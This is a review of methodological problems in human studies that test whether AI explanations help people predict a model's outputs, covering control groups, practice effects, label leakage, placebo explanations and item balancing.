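# Testing whether explanations help people predict AI models: problems of method in human studies

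## What it means to predict a model, and how studies test it

Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people, often by producing explanations. An explanation is, broadly, any information about why a model gave a particular output, such as highlighted words in a text, a set of feature weights, similar examples from the training data, or a language model's written account of its own reasons. Researchers have devised many ways to produce explanations but have found it harder to establish whether they work. In one common test, people predict a model's outputs with and without explanations. If the explanations convey something about how the model works, people should predict better with them. The model being predicted is called the task model, and simulatability is how well a person can predict its outputs.

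Studies test explanations this way partly because nobody can try a model on every input it will meet. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that people need explanations where they cannot fully specify what they want from a system, or cannot list every scenario in which it may fail. Someone who can predict what the model will do on an untried input has part of what such a list would provide. Predictions can also be marked right or wrong, unlike a participant's remark that an explanation seemed clear. The difference matters because *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 user studies, found that explanations tend to improve people's own sense of understanding but have mixed effects on understanding as measured by tasks. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) argues that people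 who consistently think they know what a model will do, but are often mistaken, can hardly claim to understand it.

### From working through a model to predicting it

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) used "simulatability" for a strict property of the model itself. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. A linear model with five features passes this test easily, but one with thousands of features does not, nor does a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree. Lipton therefore concluded that a compact neural network could be more transparent than some models with a reputation for simplicity. A tree may have a great many nodes while any single output depends only on the short path from root to leaf, so a person might be able to simulate one output without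 understanding the whole tree.

No one can step through a modern language model in this way. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version requires only that the person arrive at the model's output, by any method. It can therefore be applied to large models, but it changes what "simulatability" means. Lipton's simulatability depends on the model and on how much arithmetic a person can manage, while the kind that studies test also depends on the explanation, the person and the choice of inputs. A study can go wrong on any of these.

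Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted evaluations into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with a system's help, and researchers measure whether they do it better. Human-grounded evaluation also tests people, but on a simplified task, so researchers can recruit laypeople. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. This makes most sense once human studies have shown that the property matters. Prediction studies are human-grounded. They cost less than a trial with doctors, but Doshi-Velez and Kim left open whether success at the simplified task carries over to the real one.

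They proposed two prediction tasks. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person says what would have to change in an input for the model to give a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the second task so that the researchers edit the input and the person, who has seen the original input and its output, predicts the output on the edited input. This is easier to run at scale than asking participants to invent edits, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a paper on language models that stand in for human participants, still uses this definition.

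### Two trials with one film review

Hase and Bansal used a classifier that labels one-sentence excerpts from film reviews "positive" or "negative". One of their items illustrates both tasks.

In a forward trial, the participant first studies a batch of reviews, each shown with the task model's output, and then predicts the model's output for a new review, such as "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Most readers would probably call this review negative, but the model's output was positive, so only "positive" scores a point. Later the participant studies the same batch again, this time with explanations (such as the words that pushed each output up or down), and makes a second prediction for the new review. The new review has no explanation of its own, because many explanations state the output or make it obvious. A participant who has noticed that words like "funny" strongly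 affect this model's output now has a reason to switch to "positive".

A counterfactual trial shows the participant the same review and its output, positive, along with an edited version: "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." The English is odd because an algorithm made the edits. The participant predicts the output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original output. The explanation lists "funny" and "moment" as words that favour a positive output, and "sucks" as the one notable word against, with a weight of −0.23. The edited version keeps both favourable words, and "bothers" is a near substitute for "sucks". The explanation therefore suggests that the output will stay positive, and it did stay positive.

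*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts this two-phase procedure into notation. The original input is x, the model's output is y, the edited input is x′ and the explanation is e. A predictor P answers first without the explanation, P(x, y, x′), and then with it, P(x, y, e, x′). Because only e is added, any improvement is supposed to come from e.

Forward simulation requires participants to learn something general about the model from the study batch and remember it. In the counterfactual task, the explanation stays in view and concerns an input close to the test input, so a person could do well by understanding only how the model behaves around that input.

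### Scoring the predictions

Simulation accuracy is the share of predictions that match the task model's actual output, whether or not that output is correct. Participants need to be told this clearly. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) called the language model a "robot" and told participants to predict its answer rather than give their own.

Simulation gain is simulation accuracy with explanations minus simulation accuracy without them. On the edited film review, three of six responses were right before the explanations and five of six afterwards, so accuracy rose from 50% to 83%, a gain of 33 percentage points. That gain comes from two extra correct answers, and Hase and Bansal had picked the item as an example of success, so it illustrates little beyond the arithmetic. Hong and Roth's 28 participants answered a much larger set of questions,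 and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 2 points.

A group that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, which makes raw gains awkward to compare. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Hong and Roth's participants, this is 2.0 / 38.6, or about 5% of the possible improvement. The measure is unstable when accuracy without explanations is near 100%, because the denominator is then very small.

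All of this assumes that the task model always gives the same output for the same input, as the film classifier does. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models can give different outputs for the same input on different runs, so a prediction can be wrong about one run and right about the next.

### The kinds of explanation people receive

Feature weights give each part of the input a number for how far it pushed the output in one direction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known method. LIME removes random words from a review, records the task model's output on each reduced version, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting versions close to the original more heavily. The linear model's weights describe the task model's behaviour near that one review and may fail elsewhere.

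Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors with that limit in mind. An anchor is an if-then rule that nearly fixes the model's output. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model outputs "positive" at least 95% of the time, whatever the other words are. LIME weights for the same sentence could lead a reader to think that "not" is favourable in general, and so to mispredict the output for "not good". But an anchor gives no guidance on inputs that don't meet its condition. For one of Hase and Bansal's reviews, the anchor was the single word "bittersweet", which the edit replaced with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied.

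Prototype explanations show which training examples an input resembles. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that compares parts of a bird photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and predicts the species from a weighted sum of the similarities. The classifier uses these comparisons to make its prediction, whereas LIME and Anchors approximate a model from its inputs and outputs.

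Saliency maps highlight the regions of an image that most affect the output, typically by measuring how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel. Lipton warned that these maps are extremely local, since moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

Language models can also write out reasons for their answers. Hong and Roth used chain-of-thought reasons, which the model writes step by step before it answers, and post-hoc reasons, which it writes afterwards to justify its answer.

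### Faithfulness, plausibility, trust and task accuracy

Four other properties are easy to confuse with simulatability. The closest is faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the output. Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs, and they measure faithfulness by how much it helps. An experiment by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, suggests treating the two properties separately. Participants saw a curve with a highlighted stretch and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign it to class A or class B. The researchers had set the rule themselves (a peak in the decisive stretch meant A, a valley meant B), so they knew which highlighting was correct. In the group whose highlighting always marked the right stretch, mean simulation accuracy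 was only 69%, where guessing gives 50%, and only 23 of 51 people reached 80%. The highlighting showed participants where to look, but they still had to work out how the shape of the curve there determined the class. Simulatability therefore depends on the reader's ability to use the explanation, while faithfulness does not. Hong and Roth also caution that written reasons may improve prediction even when they are an after-the-fact story.

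An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds convincing, and still lead people to predict a model wrongly. Mayne and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model said the car should go straight on, giving as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. A reader who accepts that reason will expect the same answer when the men and women swap places, but GPT-5.2 then said the car should swerve. Across the 18 models in the study, between 5% and 15% of written reasons led every predictor to the wrong answer. The predictors were language models, and people might have been more or less suspicious. Saliency maps, which are explanations in the form of pictures, can also be convincing but misleading. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a test that replaces a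 model's learned weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, what makes it look convincing doesn't come from what the model learned.

A model's simulatability differs from its accuracy and from people's trust in it, as an example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone who learns this should predict the classifier better than before but trust it less. The 94% accuracy was a poor guide to the classifier's behavior, because someone who knew only that figure would expect it to respond to religious content.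 A film classifier that outputs "positive" for every review is perfectly simulatable, but it is wrong half the time on an even mix of positive and negative reviews. People can also trust a system without predicting its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of aircraft collision avoidance systems, which people rely on without any explanation.

### From higher accuracy to a helpful explanation

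Hong and Roth reported that simulation accuracy rose by 2 points when people had explanations. A result like this shows that the explanations help people anticipate the model only if several conditions hold, and each can fail separately.

The rise has to be larger than the variation expected from drawing different participants and questions. It also has to come from the explanation. In the two-phase procedure, people answer the same question twice, and a second look might improve some answers even without an explanation. The procedure therefore cannot guarantee that the explanation is the only difference between the two phases, although the notation adds only e.

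Even when an explanation does improve people's predictions, the improvement may have little to do with the task model. The explanation may give away the output, or it may teach people about the world. One of Hong and Roth's participants used an explanation's mention of the National School Lunch Program to reason about how many American students get lunch at school. A fact like that helps a person find the correct answer, and when the model is also correct, the prediction counts as a success even if the person has learned nothing about the model.

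A study's results also need to generalize from its own questions, people and model to those that matter in use. Hong and Roth wrote their follow-up questions in seven ways, and the gain ranged from −2 to +6 points across them, so a different choice of questions could have changed the main result. Results from students predicting a small film classifier may likewise be a weak guide to how well a doctor would predict a large diagnostic system.

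A prediction trial hardly tests the last step. The researcher picks the input, asks the question and usually insists on an answer, whereas outside the trial people have to notice for themselves that the model may be about to do something unexpected, and recognise when they cannot predict what it will do. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to measure some of this by scoring people only on inputs where they felt able to predict. An explanation could make people more accurate when they have to answer and still leave them unable to tell which of their predictions to rely on.

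## What an explained group must be compared with

Suppose a group of people read explanations of a film classifier and then predict 70% of its outputs correctly. They may have learned something from the explanations, but they could have reached that score in at least four other ways.

An explained group may score higher only because the explanations reveal the output, which people can then copy. Researchers can prevent this by removing the explanations before the test, or by testing people on inputs other than the explained ones. People can also learn how a model tends to behave from the inputs and outputs that normally accompany explanations, so the comparison group has to study the same inputs and outputs without explanations. Practice can also raise scores when the same people take a test first without explanations and then with them. To measure its effect, a separate group has to take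 the test twice without ever seeing an explanation. Finally, any extra text or colouring may make people try harder. Researchers can control for this with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the task model.

### Hase and Bansal's before-and-after test

Hase and Bansal tried to isolate the effect of explanations and dealt with several of these problems. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and tested them in person. Some students predicted the outputs of the film classifier. Others predicted the outputs of a small neural network that estimates, from a table of facts about a person, whether they earn more than $50,000 a year.

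Each student received explanations from one of five methods: LIME, Anchors, Prototype, Decision Boundary or Composite. Prototype shows the stored example most similar to the input and lists the features that matter most to the similarity. Decision Boundary changes the input one word or feature at a time until the output flips, and shows the model's score at each step. Composite combines material from the other four. The two datasets and five methods made ten conditions. The researchers assigned students to conditions at random until each condition had three complete tests, then assigned new students to Composite. Ten students took a second test with a new dataset and method. The researchers screened out two people who scored low on a comprehension check and excluded one who finished implausibly fast. That left 39 tests and 2,166 responses (1,103 forward predictions and 1,063 counterfactual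 ones).

Both tests had a Pre phase without explanations and a Post phase with them. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, then predicted the output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. In the Post phase, they studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and predicted the same inputs again. The counterfactual test also used the same items in both phases. In both tests, students saw the true labels of the examples or original inputs as well as the model's outputs.

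Hase and Bansal listed four design choices that no earlier study had combined. They kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs. They measured improvement from a baseline in which participants had seen the same examples without explanations. They balanced the items so that participants could not score well by always giving the true label. They also made participants answer every item, because letting people skip items favours explanations that apply to only a few inputs.

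The table gives accuracy in the Pre phase, then the change from Pre to Post for each method, in percentage points. The film-review and income-data columns cover the same responses as the forward-test and counterfactual-test columns, grouped by dataset instead of by test.

| | Film reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Pre accuracy | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
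| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchors | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | +9.53 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant. LIME's was 11.25 points on the income data (95% margin ±8.83), and Prototype's was 9.53 points on the counterfactual test (±8.55). No method clearly helped with the film reviews, and combining the methods did not clearly help anywhere. With margins this wide, some of the other methods may have helped without showing a significant effect.

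### No group repeated the test without explanations

Hase and Bansal's design doesn't justify their claim that any improvement in the Post phase is "attributable only to the addition of explanations". By the Post phase of the forward test, students had studied the examples twice and had already attempted every test item once. Some reported that it was hard to keep in mind what they had learned from the examples while making predictions. A second reading just before the retest would help with that, even without explanations. Students also had to rate the explanations, which gave them a reason to study the examples more closely the second time.

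The results give mixed evidence of a practice effect. On the counterfactual test, all five methods gained, by an average of 6.1 points. A benefit from answering the same questions again would produce this pattern, but so would five explanations that each help a little. Prototype's gain, the only significant one on this test, was just 4.3 points above the average of the other four. If practice explains what those four gained, it would also explain more than half of Prototype's gain. On the forward test, the average change was only 0.2 points, even though students had restudied the examples, so practice cannot have added much there unless the explanations lowered scores. LIME's result on the income data looks more secure than Prototype's, since it was 8.2 points above the average of the other four methods on that data.

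Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that participants in this design always see the items first without explanations and then with them, so learning can bias the result. In their own experiments, different people took part in each condition. Crowd workers learned to predict image classifiers over three sessions, each with five training images followed by a test on seven new ones, and nobody saw explanations during the tests. For a classifier that separated huskies from wolves, the group that never saw explanations predicted 55.7% of outputs correctly after the first session, 66.2% after the second and 62.9% after the third. On a task with two families of leaves, the group without explanations rose from 70.1% to 76.8% and then 78.6%. On a third task, with two species of fox, its accuracy was the same after the last session as after the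 first.

If these researchers had used a single group and introduced explanations in the second session, they could have credited the explanations with a 10-point gain on the huskies that people achieved without seeing any explanations. Their participants saw new training images in each session, unlike Hase and Bansal's students, so the practice effect in the earlier study was presumably smaller, though nobody measured it.

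Hase and Bansal considered another possible cause of the gains, regression to the mean. A group that happens to do badly on the first test will probably score closer to the average on the second, whatever happens in between. They replied that the largest gains came from groups whose Pre accuracy was above the overall mean or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it. They also estimated Pre accuracy with a statistical model that pulls low group scores towards the overall average. This is a reasonable answer to regression, but it doesn't address practice, which can raise people's scores whether they started above or below the average.

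A parallel control group would deal with both. Researchers would randomly assign some people to go through the whole sequence, including the second look at the examples, without ever seeing an explanation. The effect of the explanations would then be:

effect = (Post − Pre in the explained group) − (Post − Pre in the control group)

If the control group gained 4 points on the counterfactual test, Prototype's estimated effect would fall from 9.53 points to 5.53, and it would stay the same if the control group gained nothing. Adding a second group also adds sampling error, which makes the estimate less precise, and this matters in a study of 32 people. Researchers often handle order effects by reversing the order for half the participants, but that would not work here because people cannot forget explanations they have already read.

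Hong and Roth's more recent study used the same order and also had no group that repeated the questions unaided. Their gain of 2 points is small enough that a second attempt could account for all of it.

### What people learn from the model's answers alone

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained, using separate groups of people. Two years later, Hase and Bansal also stated that no earlier evaluation had made this comparison, which was incorrect.

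Their task model did visual question answering, giving short answers to questions about images. The researchers introduced it to 280 crowd workers as "Vicki". Each worker got one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and 100 images, 50 for training and 50 for testing. Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly. Others predicted Vicki's exact answer, which is closer to simulation accuracy as other studies measure it. In the exact-answer task, many images were unrelated to the question, but the model answered anyway, so workers had to learn how it behaved when no sensible answer existed.

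In some groups, workers found out after each training guess what Vicki had done. This feedback raised the share of exact answers they predicted correctly on the test images from 21.27% to 51.11%. Learning which answers are common explains only part of the gain, because always giving Vicki's most frequent answer to the question would have scored 31.43%. The workers had also learned how the answers depended on the images, such as that Vicki counts people badly and relies on the rough layout of the scene. On the easier task of predicting whether Vicki would succeed or fail, feedback raised accuracy from 62.66% to about 75.8%, while always predicting success would have scored 58.29%.

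Explanations produced no detectable further improvement. The researchers tried a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its five most likely answers (with the answers hidden), maps of the image regions and words the model weighted most heavily, and heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that marks the parts of an image that contributed to an output. In the main comparison, workers saw explanations during both training and testing. An explanation shown during testing can reveal the output, but that would have raised the explained groups' scores, so it cannot explain why they did no better. Hase and Bansal criticised the study for explaining the same items that people had to predict. However, one group saw explanations only during training, and it did no better than people who had feedback alone. Explanations shown only during testing, to workers without feedback, didn't help either.

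The reason may be that some of these explanations contained little that anyone could use. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict Vicki's failures from its confidence in its top five answers. The network was right 61.43% of the time, about 3 points better than always predicting success, and workers could hardly have learned much more from a bar chart of the same numbers. A network given the question and the Grad-CAM map reached 73.14%, so the maps may have been more informative, but workers with feedback were already slightly more accurate than that. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they also found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations that were not there.

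Here, comparing a group given explained examples with a group given nothing would have shown a gain of around 30 points, even though the explanations made no detectable contribution. Examples do not always teach so much, though. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 173 crowd workers could predict classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. During training, all workers, including the control groups that saw no explanations, could edit the reviews and watch the output change. The control group for a simple linear model correctly predicted only 53.1% of its outputs, and the control group for BERT, a neural language model, predicted 57.1%. Workers who saw explanations after each training guess scored 54.5% on the linear model and between 55.7% and 60.5% on BERT, depending on the kind of explanation. None of these differences was statistically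 significant. Because the value of examples varies so much between tasks, each study has to measure it with a group that sees the examples without explanations.

### When the explanation reveals the output

An explanation can give away a model's output without conveying how the model works, a problem called label leakage. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) describe an extreme case, the "Trojan explanation", which highlights the first word of a text when the output is 0 and the second word when it is 1. Anyone who spots the code can predict every output without knowing why the model produces it. Pruthi and colleagues therefore argue for showing explanations during training and removing them for the test, so that people have to predict from the input alone. They tested this with machine-learning models instead of people, but the argument applies equally to people.

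A test without explanations measures what people remember and can generalise, but some explanations are meant to help with the case in front of the reader. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) kept the explanation in view and tried to correct the score. They used written reasons, which easily leak the answer. One question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with "exhaustion" among the choices. The model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", from which an observer can get the answer without reading the question.

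Their measure requires three predictions for every item. The observer predicts the model's output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the item goes into the leaking group, and otherwise it goes into the non-leaking group. Each item then scores 1 if the observer was right with both but wrong with the input alone, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if the explanation made no difference. The last step is to average the scores within each group and take the midpoint of the two averages:

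adjusted score = ½ × (average change in leaking items + average change in non-leaking items)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 of 100 explanations leak, and that on those items the observer goes from 63 correct predictions to 90, a gain of 30 points. On the other 10 items the observer drops from 6 correct to 4, a loss of 20 points. Overall accuracy rises from 69% to 94%, so the ordinary simulation gain is 25 points. The adjusted score is only 5 points, because it averages the 30-point gain and the 20-point loss with equal weight, even though the first group has nine times as many items.

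The correction reversed the ranking of two sets of explanations in a test with a language model as the observer and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The observer was 92.31% accurate with explanations from one of the tested systems and 90.11% accurate with explanations written by people. After the correction, the system's explanations scored −1.31 points and the human explanations scored 14.73.

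Giving the two groups equal weight is a problem when one group is very small. In a second task, which asks how one sentence bears on the truth of another, about 97% of the human explanations leaked the answer, so the remaining 3% determined half the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) raises a related objection, that very frequent leakage may overwhelm the averaging.

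Sorting items by leakage does not stop it from influencing the score, although Hase and colleagues hold that it does. Within the leaking group, an observer who has the leaked answer is still compared with one who has only the input, so copying the answer still earns points. The non-leaking group has the opposite bias, because it collects the explanations that pointed the observer to a wrong answer. Items can also count as leaking by chance, since an observer who learns nothing from an explanation will still guess correctly a third of the time when there are three answers to choose from. When three of the researchers acted as the observer for 600 items, they agreed with the language model about whether the explanation leaked on 468 of them, or 78%.

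The adjusted score can expose a method that succeeds mostly by giving away answers, but it is a rough correction, and *FRAME* (2022) points out that no protocol existed for checking how reliable such measures are. It is safer to test observers on inputs other than those explained, where the purpose of the explanation allows it. Where it doesn't, researchers can add a condition in which the explanation only names the output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends this after such an explanation beat every real method in a test that used language models as observers and hid the class names. If a method does no better than this condition, the study has not shown that the method conveys anything more than the answer.

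### Placebo explanations

A control group with no explanations sees less on the screen than the explained group and may spend less effort on the task. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) notes that researchers often use such control groups, although early studies suggest that empty explanations can satisfy users about as well as informative ones.

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an experiment with 796 crowd workers that included a placebo group. In each of ten trials, participants saw explanations of two models that estimate Airbnb prices and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world, but they did not predict any outputs. The researchers had trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and tested both on New York, so the New York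 model was the right choice. The explanations were bar charts of feature weights. Some participants saw weights from ridge or lasso regression, which are simple linear models, or from SHAP, which divides a model's output among its input features. The placebo group saw random weights in the same chart format.

Random weights cannot help anyone choose, so the placebo group should have been right half the time. It was right 54.8% of the time, better than the ridge group (50.9%) and about level with the lasso group (54.2%). The SHAP group scored 61.6%. The placebo group scored 49.5% with the smaller set of features and 60.2% when the researchers added several more. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants picked the model with the lower error on the screen, although the instructions had told them not to rely on it. That rule gives the right answer in five of ten trials with the smaller set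 and six of ten with the larger one, very close to the placebo group's scores.

With the larger set of features, the SHAP group was right 69.5% of the time, 19.5 points better than guessing but only 9.3 points better than the placebo group, which saw random weights. Comparing the SHAP group only with guessing would therefore have overstated how much the SHAP weights helped. The experiment cannot show whether the random charts made people try harder, because every group saw a chart of some kind. It also doesn't show how well anyone could have predicted the models' prices.

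Other placebo studies also measure something other than prediction by people. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which crowd workers solved chess puzzles with an AI assistant and did better on tests after useful explanations than after placebo ones. The content of the explanations evidently mattered, but the tests measured skill at chess. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used prediction tasks, but the judges were language models. Written explanations raised the judges' confidence without improving their accuracy, and a placebo control showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content.

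Colin and colleagues gave separate groups of people real explanations, no explanation or a placebo, and had them predict a classifier's outputs. The placebo was a heat map of whatever stands out visually in an image, computed without reference to the classifier. Compared with the group given no explanation, the placebo group's accuracy was 5% lower on the huskies and wolves, 2% higher on the leaves and 6% lower on the foxes. The researchers concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but these differences are too small and inconsistent to support that. The placebo clearly did not produce a large improvement, though, so extra engagement probably does not account for the success of Grad-CAM on the huskies and wolves, where people who trained with it averaged 82.5% over the three sessions, compared with 61.6% for those with no explanation.

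The choice of placebo still affects the size of the result. The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, but the placebo map showed what catches the eye, which is probably the animal. It may have led people away from the features that matter, and the placebo group averaged only 58.6%. Grad-CAM's advantage is 23.9 points over that group and 20.9 over people with no explanation. The researchers needed the group with no explanation to tell how much of the advantage came from the placebo misleading people, and the placebo group to rule out the possibility that any heat map would have done as well.

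## Which inputs people are asked about

Even with a good comparison group, a study shows only whether explanations raised people's accuracy on the inputs it tested. Those inputs are a tiny fraction of what the task model could receive, and explanations that raise accuracy on one selection can lower it on another. The selection affects how well people score when they ignore the model, and whether the explanations are relevant to what people must predict.

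### Predicting the correct answer instead of the model's

Someone who knows nothing about the task model can simply give their own best answer to every item. If the model is usually right and the person is too, the two will usually match. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model is right with probability a, the person is right with probability h, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

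agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

With a = 0.9 and h = 0.85, this is 0.765 + 0.015, or 78%. The person reaches a fairly high simulation accuracy without thinking about the model.

A control group using the same strategy would also score 78%, so the strategy doesn't bias the comparison unless explanations change people's own answers, which they often do. Each point added to people's own accuracy, h, adds 2a − 1 points to simulation accuracy, which is 0.8 points here. If the explanations contain facts that raise people's own accuracy from 85% to 95%, simulation accuracy rises from 78% to 86%, and the study records an 8-point gain even though people have learned nothing about the model.

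Written reasons, such as the one that mentioned the National School Lunch Program, are especially likely to do this. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* checked for this with a language model as the predictor. Reading the step-by-step reasons of a model called Llama-3 raised the predictor's accuracy on Llama-3's answers to questions about a passage by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasons also raised its accuracy on other models' answers, by 18.2 points on average. So most of the benefit was not specific to Llama-3, and may have come from a better understanding of the passage.

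The usual defence is to balance the items so that the task model is right on half of them. With a = 0.5, the agreement becomes 0.5h + 0.5(1 − h), which is 50% whatever h is, so people gain nothing by improving their own answers. Colin and colleagues followed Hase and Bansal in balancing the items for two of their three image tasks, the two that involved familiar animals. Unlike Hase and Bansal, they withheld the true labels during training, because they thought the labels served no purpose and could bias people.

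The 50% figure assumes that people's errors are independent of the model's, but people and models often struggle with the same items. Suppose the person is still right on 85% of all items, but on only half of those the model gets wrong. Out of 100 ordinary items, both are right on 80 and both are wrong on 5, so they agree on 85. On a balanced set, the person matches the model on 89% of the items it gets right (80 out of 90) and on 50% of those it gets wrong, which averages to 69%. Balancing lowers the strategy's score, but not to 50%. The baseline is therefore the control group's score, and a researcher who has no control group and uses 50% instead may wrongly attribute 19 percentage points to the explanations.

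Balancing by correctness leaves another shortcut open. If the model outputs "positive" on 70% of the balanced items, a person who always predicts "positive" scores 70%. To block both shortcuts in a two-answer task, researchers need equal numbers of each of the four combinations of true label and model output.

### What balancing costs, and how to reweight the results

A model that is wrong on 10% of inputs in normal use is wrong on 50% of the items in a balanced test. If the examples people study beforehand are also balanced, they will greatly overestimate how often the model is wrong, and may predict errors everywhere.

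Even if people's expectations stay accurate, a balanced score gives the model's errors five times their normal weight. This can reverse a result. Imagine an explanation that makes people much better at spotting errors and slightly too suspicious of everything else:

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the model is right | 90% | 80% | −10 |
| Accuracy where the model is wrong | 20% | 60% | +40 |
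| Balanced score | 55% | 70% | +15 |
| Score when the model is right 90% of the time | 83% | 78% | −5 |

The last row comes from reweighting. Researchers run the study with balanced items, then weight the two accuracies by how common each kind of item is in use:

accuracy in use = a × (accuracy where the model is right) + (1 − a) × (accuracy where it is wrong)

Which score matters more depends on why someone needs to predict the model. Someone who has to catch its mistakes may accept losing 10 points of accuracy on routine cases to gain 40 on the errors, but the same trade leaves someone who wants to know what the model will do next worse off. It is best to report the two accuracies separately so that readers can apply their own weights. Separate figures also make it easier to detect the true-label strategy. If the errors are independent, a person with h = 0.85 who ignores the model would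 match it on about 85% of the items it gets right and 15% of those it gets wrong.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. With a = 0.9, half of the items receive nine-tenths of the weight. If responses vary about equally on both kinds of item, 100 balanced items estimate accuracy in use only as precisely as 61 items drawn at random. Reweighting also cannot correct for what participants came to believe during the study. If they saw the model fail half the time and adjusted their predictions, their accuracy on each kind of item has already changed. Researchers can reduce this problem by balancing only the test items and showing the study examples in their natural proportions.

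### When people may decline to predict

Most of the studies so far made people answer every item. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) instead separates coverage, which is how often people think they can predict a model, from precision, which is how accurate those predictions are. It counts the effort an explanation demands as a third property.

Ribeiro and colleagues measured all three in their later study of Anchors, with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students browsed ten of a model's predictions, then tried to predict its output on ten random inputs. They made ten more predictions after seeing one explanation (a LIME explanation or an anchor) and another ten after seeing a second. The researchers told them to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

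The table covers two of the tasks, in which students predicted the outputs of a model of people's income and a model of whether released prisoners will be arrested again. Multiplying coverage by precision gives roughly the share of all items that students predicted correctly.

| | Income: coverage | Income: precision | Income: correct out of all | Re-arrest: coverage | Re-arrest: precision | Re-arrest: correct out of all |
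|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% |
| One LIME explanation | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |
| Two LIME explanations | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% |

On the income model, students made no wrong predictions after seeing one anchor, compared with about 28 per 100 items after one LIME explanation. They were also faster with the anchor, taking 13 seconds per prediction rather than 28.5. The anchor therefore scores very well on precision, but students who saw it declined to predict 57% of the items and made no more correct predictions overall than students with no explanation.

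An anchor states the condition under which it applies, so readers can tell when they don't know what the model will do. This is useful wherever they can check the model's output instead of guessing it. But the students with anchors and the students with LIME were in effect scored on different items, and precision alone can't distinguish an explanation that conveys a lot about the model from one that leads people to attempt only the easiest items.

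Requiring students to answer every item might have changed the ranking. If they had guessed on every item they declined and been right half the time, accuracy on the income model would have been 72% with one anchor and 66% with one LIME explanation. On the re-arrest model, it would have been 62% with one anchor and 77% with one LIME explanation. Real guesses might be right more often, so these figures only show how much the ranking depends on how declined items are scored.

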